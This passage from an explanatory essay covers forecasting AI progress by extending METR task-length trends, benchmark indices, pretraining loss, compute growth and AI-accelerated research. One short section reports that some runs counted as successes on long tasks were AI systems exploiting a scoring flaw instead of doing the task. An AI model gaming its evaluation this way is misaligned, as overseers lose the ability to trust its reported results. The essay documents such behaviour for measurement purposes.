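A line through the first four seasons' scores slopes downward, so extending it in mid-2025 would have predicted that the AI team would fall further behind every year. By the following spring the team had almost caught up. Four scores were too few to show even the direction of progress, because each came from a limited set of questions and a changing field of competitors. The ForecastBench line did better partly because it used data from many models that had answered comparable questions.

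### From three years to thirty

The success of one-year forecasts is weak evidence that thirty-year forecasts will succeed. The table gives a rough idea of how weak, using Farmer and Lafond's formula for technology costs. It assumes four years of data and measures errors on a logarithmic scale.

| Horizon | Typical error compared with one year | Share of error variance from misjudging the trend |
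|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 20% |
| 3 years | 2.0 | 43% |
| 30 years | 14.3 | 88% |

A forecaster can therefore do well for a year or two while being badly wrong about the long-run rate. The real errors could be larger, because the formula assumes a constant rate and AI's rate changed in 2024.

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, so these data don't support trusting someone's view about 2100 because of their recent accuracy. They also don't prove that forecasting skill is useless over long periods. The participants' scores were close together, and many of the questions had little to do with AI, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest relationship.

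In the AI Digest survey, too, respondents who expected machines to surpass people at everything by 2030 forecast 2025 about as accurately as those who expected it later. Epoch AI's explanation is that two people can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive. They disagree because one of them thinks the benchmarks leave out much of what matters, so better forecasts of scores won't settle the question.

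It may also explain why the standing panel's long-run views have moved so little. In spring 2026, Forecasting Research Institute staff asked about AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Without that assumption, the experts give it an even chance of arriving by the late 2050s. On a ten-level scale of social impact, their average expectation for AI in 2040 rose only from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. They might be right that benchmark results are a poor guide to the rest of the economy, or they might be revising too slowly, as researchers appear to have done before 2023.

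A few recent forecasts looked further ahead, including Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario written in 2021. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds that its technical predictions mostly held up, including that chatbots would learn to write notes to themselves and then become agents, but that its political and cultural predictions mostly did not. Nardo attributes the technical success to Kokotajlo trusting straight lines on logarithmic graphs even when they implied strange outcomes. Five years is a better test than one, but readers know this scenario because it did well, and nobody has graded a full set of similar scenarios from 2021.

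AI forecasters could eventually supply larger samples, since they can answer thousands of questions cheaply. Alexander notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that they now match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how quickly this skill declines on other kinds of questions. The probabilities that Tetlock and colleagues collected on borders and nuclear weapons are still the only graded ones for horizons of decades.

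The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance, and domain experts gave it 9 percent. The answers will show how well people forecast AI over eight years, starting just before ChatGPT's release.

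## Extending the measured trends in AI

Most numerical forecasts of AI now extend one of three series: the length of the tasks that AI systems complete, a combined score on many benchmarks, or the accuracy with which a model predicts text. Progress sped up in all three, but in different years. A forecaster therefore has to choose both a series and which years of data to extend, and either choice can move a predicted date by years.

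### How long a task AI can complete

Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed rating an AI system by how long its tasks take people. METR, where they did the work, builds the series in four steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR averages the times of those who succeed.
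2. An AI system attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-curve running downhill, to show how the system's success rate falls as tasks get longer.
4. The system's rating is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

METR calls this rating a "time horizon". It measures how difficult tasks are, not how long AI takes to do them or how far ahead a forecast looks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI usually finishes such tasks several times faster than a person.

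OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, reached about 110 minutes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and two months later the company's Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on that set of tasks.

The table starts from 16 hours in April 2026 and extends the series at four rates. A month of work is 167 hours, and a year is 2,000.

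| Window | Doubling time | A month of work | A year of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | March 2028 | April 2030 |
| 2019 to February 2026 | 183 days | December 2027 | October 2029 |
| 2023 to 2026 | 129 days | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| May 2024 to April 2026 | about 103 days | March 2027 | March 2028 |

The first rate is the original from Kwa and colleagues. The second comes from *AGI Progress Journal* (2026), a personal blog, and predates a small correction to METR's data. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the third, with a 95 percent range of 104 to 158 days. The last compares just two models, Mythos Preview and GPT-4o. METR first estimated GPT-4o's time horizon at about nine minutes.

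Extending the trend from only the last two years, instead of the whole series, moves the forecast date for year-long tasks about a year and a half earlier. According to Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), the original forecast was that AI would automate many month-long software tasks within five years, by early 2030. All four rates now give an earlier date for month-long tasks.

None of these trends gives a usable forecast for thirty years ahead. Even at the slowest rate, by 2056 AI would complete tasks that would take a person nearly 500 times the age of the universe. The measure stops being meaningful long before then, because METR has to time people who can do the tasks.

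The forecast also depends on which growth curve is used. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejected an S-curve because growth had shown no sign of slowing, and without slowing, small differences in the data would give very different ceilings. By February 2026, *AGI Progress Journal* found that an exponential with a rising growth rate fitted best.

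A 50 percent success rate is too low for most work. At 80 percent, Mythos Preview's task length was about 3 hours, a fifth of its length at 50 percent. METR finds that task lengths at the two success rates grow at similar rates, so with a doubling every 129 days, the 80 percent series is about ten months behind. If the same logistic curve held at 99 percent, the task length would be about four minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent figure because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

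According to Metavert, reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of the runs that had counted as successes on tasks longer than eight hours. In these runs, the AI had exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and say that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

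### Many benchmarks on one scale

Most benchmarks stop being useful within a few years because the best models get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, join short-lived benchmarks into one long series. Their method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and chooses the values that best reproduce the scores in this formula:

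expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The constant a sets how sharply a benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Researchers can compare two models tested on different benchmarks if other models were tested on both.

Epoch AI publishes an index of this kind, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic has an internal version. On Anthropic's version, GPT-4o scores 127 and o3 scores 149. If a is 0.1 and GPT-4o gets 50 percent on some benchmark, o3 should get about 90 percent on it. The points have no meaning outside the formula, so a 20-point gain at the top of the scale may not be as useful as one at the bottom.

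The index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. Extending only the last two years of data therefore gives about twice the yearly gain of extending the data from before the change, and a line fitted to the whole series gives a figure in between.

The break came when companies began large-scale *reinforcement learning* on reasoning problems. In this second stage of training, a model tries many solutions, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of capability and found it in three. The exception was WeirdML, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions. If so, part of the acceleration is specific to the kinds of work companies chose to train for.

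### How well a model predicts text

Before reinforcement learning, developers train a model to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to score this stage. Take the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

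A lower loss is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 41 percent would have a loss of about 0.9.

OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that loss is the number to follow, because most other techniques only harness the intelligence that prediction produces.

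Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Starting from a loss of 0.9, two years at the old rate would raise the typical probability of the correct token from 41 to 42 percent, while two years at the new rate would raise it to 56 percent. Over the whole series, loss fell by an average of roughly 0.05 a year, which doesn't match the rate in either period.

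The loss cannot keep falling linearly at the new rate for long. It would go from 0.9 to zero in under six years, and a loss of zero would mean predicting every token with certainty. Some code is unpredictable, so the lowest possible loss is above zero, though nobody knows how far above.

The break could come from a backlog of ordinary improvements arriving together rather than from a lasting acceleration. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) reports that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up this first stage of training. OpenAI's president had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the rate should fall again once OpenAI has used up the backlog. The loss curve covers less than a year after the break, which is too short to distinguish a backlog from a new trend.

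Part of the break could also be an artefact of measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects so, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), though Mowshowitz doubts it. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, which may have caused such an artefact. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict. A comparison that doesn't correct for this would hide some of the progress made in 2024, making the old trend look too slow and the break too sharp.

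The loss also misses everything that happens after the first stage. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these comparisons from Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan:

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that reinforcement learning accounts for much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3. The loss showed hardly any progress in 2024, just as the capability index sped up. In 2026, by contrast, the loss broke from its trend while the capability indices did not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet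 och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

### Money, power, data and better methods

By public estimates, the computing power used in the largest training runs grew more than fourfold a year, while the best chips got about 35 percent faster a year. Developers had to cover the difference by roughly tripling their spending each year. At that pace, if the largest training run costs $1 billion today, the largest in ten years would cost about $59 trillion, half of the world's annual economic output. Electricity would run short sooner. If chips' energy efficiency improves as fast as their speed, and the largest run draws 100 megawatts today, the largest run eight years from now would draw more power than the whole United States uses.

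If training budgets stall around 2030, AI progress may not stall with them, although many forecasters argued for a time that it would. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some of its most advanced, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25. If that figure had grown fourfold a year, it would have passed 10^27 by 2026. Kaplan attributes most of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, though computing power still matters for running the experiments that find them.

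Estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary a good deal. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates in which the computing power needed for a given result halves every six to eight months, a gain of about three to four times a year. Ho and colleagues estimate a gain of about six times a year.

Much of the gain may come from better training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of the published model designs and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer designs 3.7 times. If the two effects multiply, the total gain is about 44 times in six years, or 1.9 times a year, well below the other estimates.

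The small size of the models may explain the difference, because some methods help much more in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a design that is 1.1 times as efficient as the old one in a small run and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. Such gains depend on growing computing power, so past progress in algorithms would overstate what researchers could achieve if that growth stopped. Davidson expects the effect to be small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months on training runs of about their current size.

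Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models. Record scores therefore rise faster than the scores a customer can get for a fixed price.

### AI that speeds up AI research

A newer argument for expecting the trends to continue, or even accelerate, is that AI now helps to build its successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check whether AI was the main cause.

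Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what a doubling would require. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The calculation treats capability as the product of computing power and the efficiency of algorithms, which makes their growth rates add up:

growth in capability = growth in computing power + growth in efficiency

Suppose buying more chips and improving efficiency each contributed 1 unit of progress a year. Doubling the total from 2 to 4 without buying chips any faster would require efficiency's contribution to rise from 1 to 3. Research needs labour and experiments. If they matter equally, and the computing power for experiments stays the same, tripling the output takes 3², or nine, times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine, then raises it to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.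 Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

Measures of AI's help therefore depend on which step in this chain they cover. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–25. By the third quarter of 2026, their daily output was more than 45 times the 2024 level, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Capability grew only about twice as fast as before.

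If AI speeds up research and the results speed it up further, progress follows something like the hyperbolic rule that von Foerster applied to population. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) draws a similar conclusion and adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. The extrapolation rests on a single company's doubling, which METR could estimate only roughly.

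The doubling may have another cause. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a comment thread still active after METR's assessment, separates the capability index by company. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Nobody credited AI assistants with OpenAI's speedup, because the assistants were not yet good enough. Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later, which would be a one-time speedup. METR's redacted evidence might rule this out, but readers cannot check.

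Other companies report mixed results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October its AI agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

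Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. But at the end of November Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The October finding is better supported because it came with measurements.

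Companies could also slow down on purpose. In November Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay.

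Pachocki's proposal goes further by setting limits on loss that companies would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think this would help, though less than other proposals would. They warn that companies could game the limits, for example with a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so stay within the limits. Kaplan expects companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning instead. A limit could then flatten the loss curve while capability kept rising, and a forecaster who followed only the loss would wrongly conclude that progress had stopped.

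### A forecast from 2024

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, the best-known forecast built from such trends. He estimated that computing power and the efficiency of algorithms were each growing roughly threefold a year, for a combined gain of about tenfold. He added gains from turning chatbots into agents that use tools and work for longer, and concluded that by 2027 AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher.

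| Forecast | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI outpaces college graduates by 2025 or 2026 | True of exams, mathematics and much programming, but not of all graduate work |
| OpenAI earns at a rate of $10 billion a year by early 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together were at about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024 |
| A large technology company earns $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026 | Anthropic was at about $65 billion in September |
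| The largest training runs use about 100 times GPT-4's computing power around 2026 | Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than about 5 times as much |
| AI does the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | Not yet due |

The revenue forecasts extended a trend of doubling every six months. Both were too high, but the second was off by less than a factor of two after more than two years of very fast growth. His forecast of what AI could do has held up better than those of most people surveyed at the time.

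His forecast of computing power was the least accurate part, at least judging by Anthropic's models. They became about as capable as he expected with perhaps a twentieth of the computing power he forecast, so better algorithms and reinforcement learning must have contributed more than he assumed. These errors partly cancelled out, as they did in the chip industry's forecasts of transistor counts. His method would have been less accurate if algorithms had improved only at the rate he assumed.

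The last forecast is the most important, and it could still fail. OpenAI's agents finish fewer than half of their short research tasks, and the company is still working toward an automated AI researcher, which it aims to have by March 2028. People remember this essay, like Kokotajlo's scenario from 2021, partly because its forecasts did well.

### From test scores to work

People who extend these curves to predict far more capable AI within a few years assume that skill on tests carries over to work. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and a computer can check the answers. Real jobs depend on earlier conversations, familiarity with a project and other people's opinions. METR therefore compares an AI that can do eight-hour tasks to a new employee or contractor given eight hours, not to someone who knows the project well. The AI scored substantially worse when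 people judged its work as a whole than when the work was checked automatically.

In its November update, METR tested judgement directly by having AI models design new tests of AI, and its researchers didn't consider any of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI would need the same kind of judgement to choose research directions, which it would have to do for research to accelerate without people. But poor results today don't show that judgement is improving slowly, since METR has found similar exponential growth in task length in other fields, from different starting levels.

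People who expect limits emphasise that some recent gains can happen only once, such as those from companies adopting reinforcement learning and OpenAI releasing its backlog of improvements. Budgets also can't triple every year for long. These arguments make a slowdown likely at some point, but critics could have made similar arguments about training budgets before Anthropic showed how much it had achieved with modest budgets. The progress also extends beyond tests. AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and customers pay tens of billions of dollars a year for its work. But mathematics and programming are the fields where a computer can most easily check an answer, so these successes don't establish how far AI will get in other fields.

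In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's capability to keep rising quickly, but think its effects will come more slowly because people and organisations take longer to change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. METR's results on judgement fit this view, and so does American productivity, which grew by an ordinary 2.4 percent over the latest year while AI's test scores rose sharply.

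Their view is weakest when applied to AI companies. An AI company can use a better model in its own research within days, without waiting for customers, regulators or a redesigned factory. AI could therefore change hospitals and schools slowly but quickly change the industry that determines how fast AI capability grows. Google DeepMind's steady index suggests that fast change is not automatic even there.

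In an early survey from 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters whether AI progress would triple in speed for some two-year period before 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 percent chance and the median superforecaster 8 percent. When told to suppose that AI could outdo people at month-long research projects, they gave medians of 20.5 and 18 percent. Most of the gap disappeared, which suggests that the two groups disagreed more about whether AI would gain that ability than about its effect on the pace of progress.

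The groups were much further apart on whether society would see extreme events, such as the world's energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18 percent for every such event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. The gap remained even when they supposed that AI progress had sped up threefold or tenfold. The superforecasters expected physical obstacles and human intervention to hold back the effects. The sample was tiny, but the two groups could agree on a capability curve and still give median probabilities for these events that differed by a factor of more than thirty.
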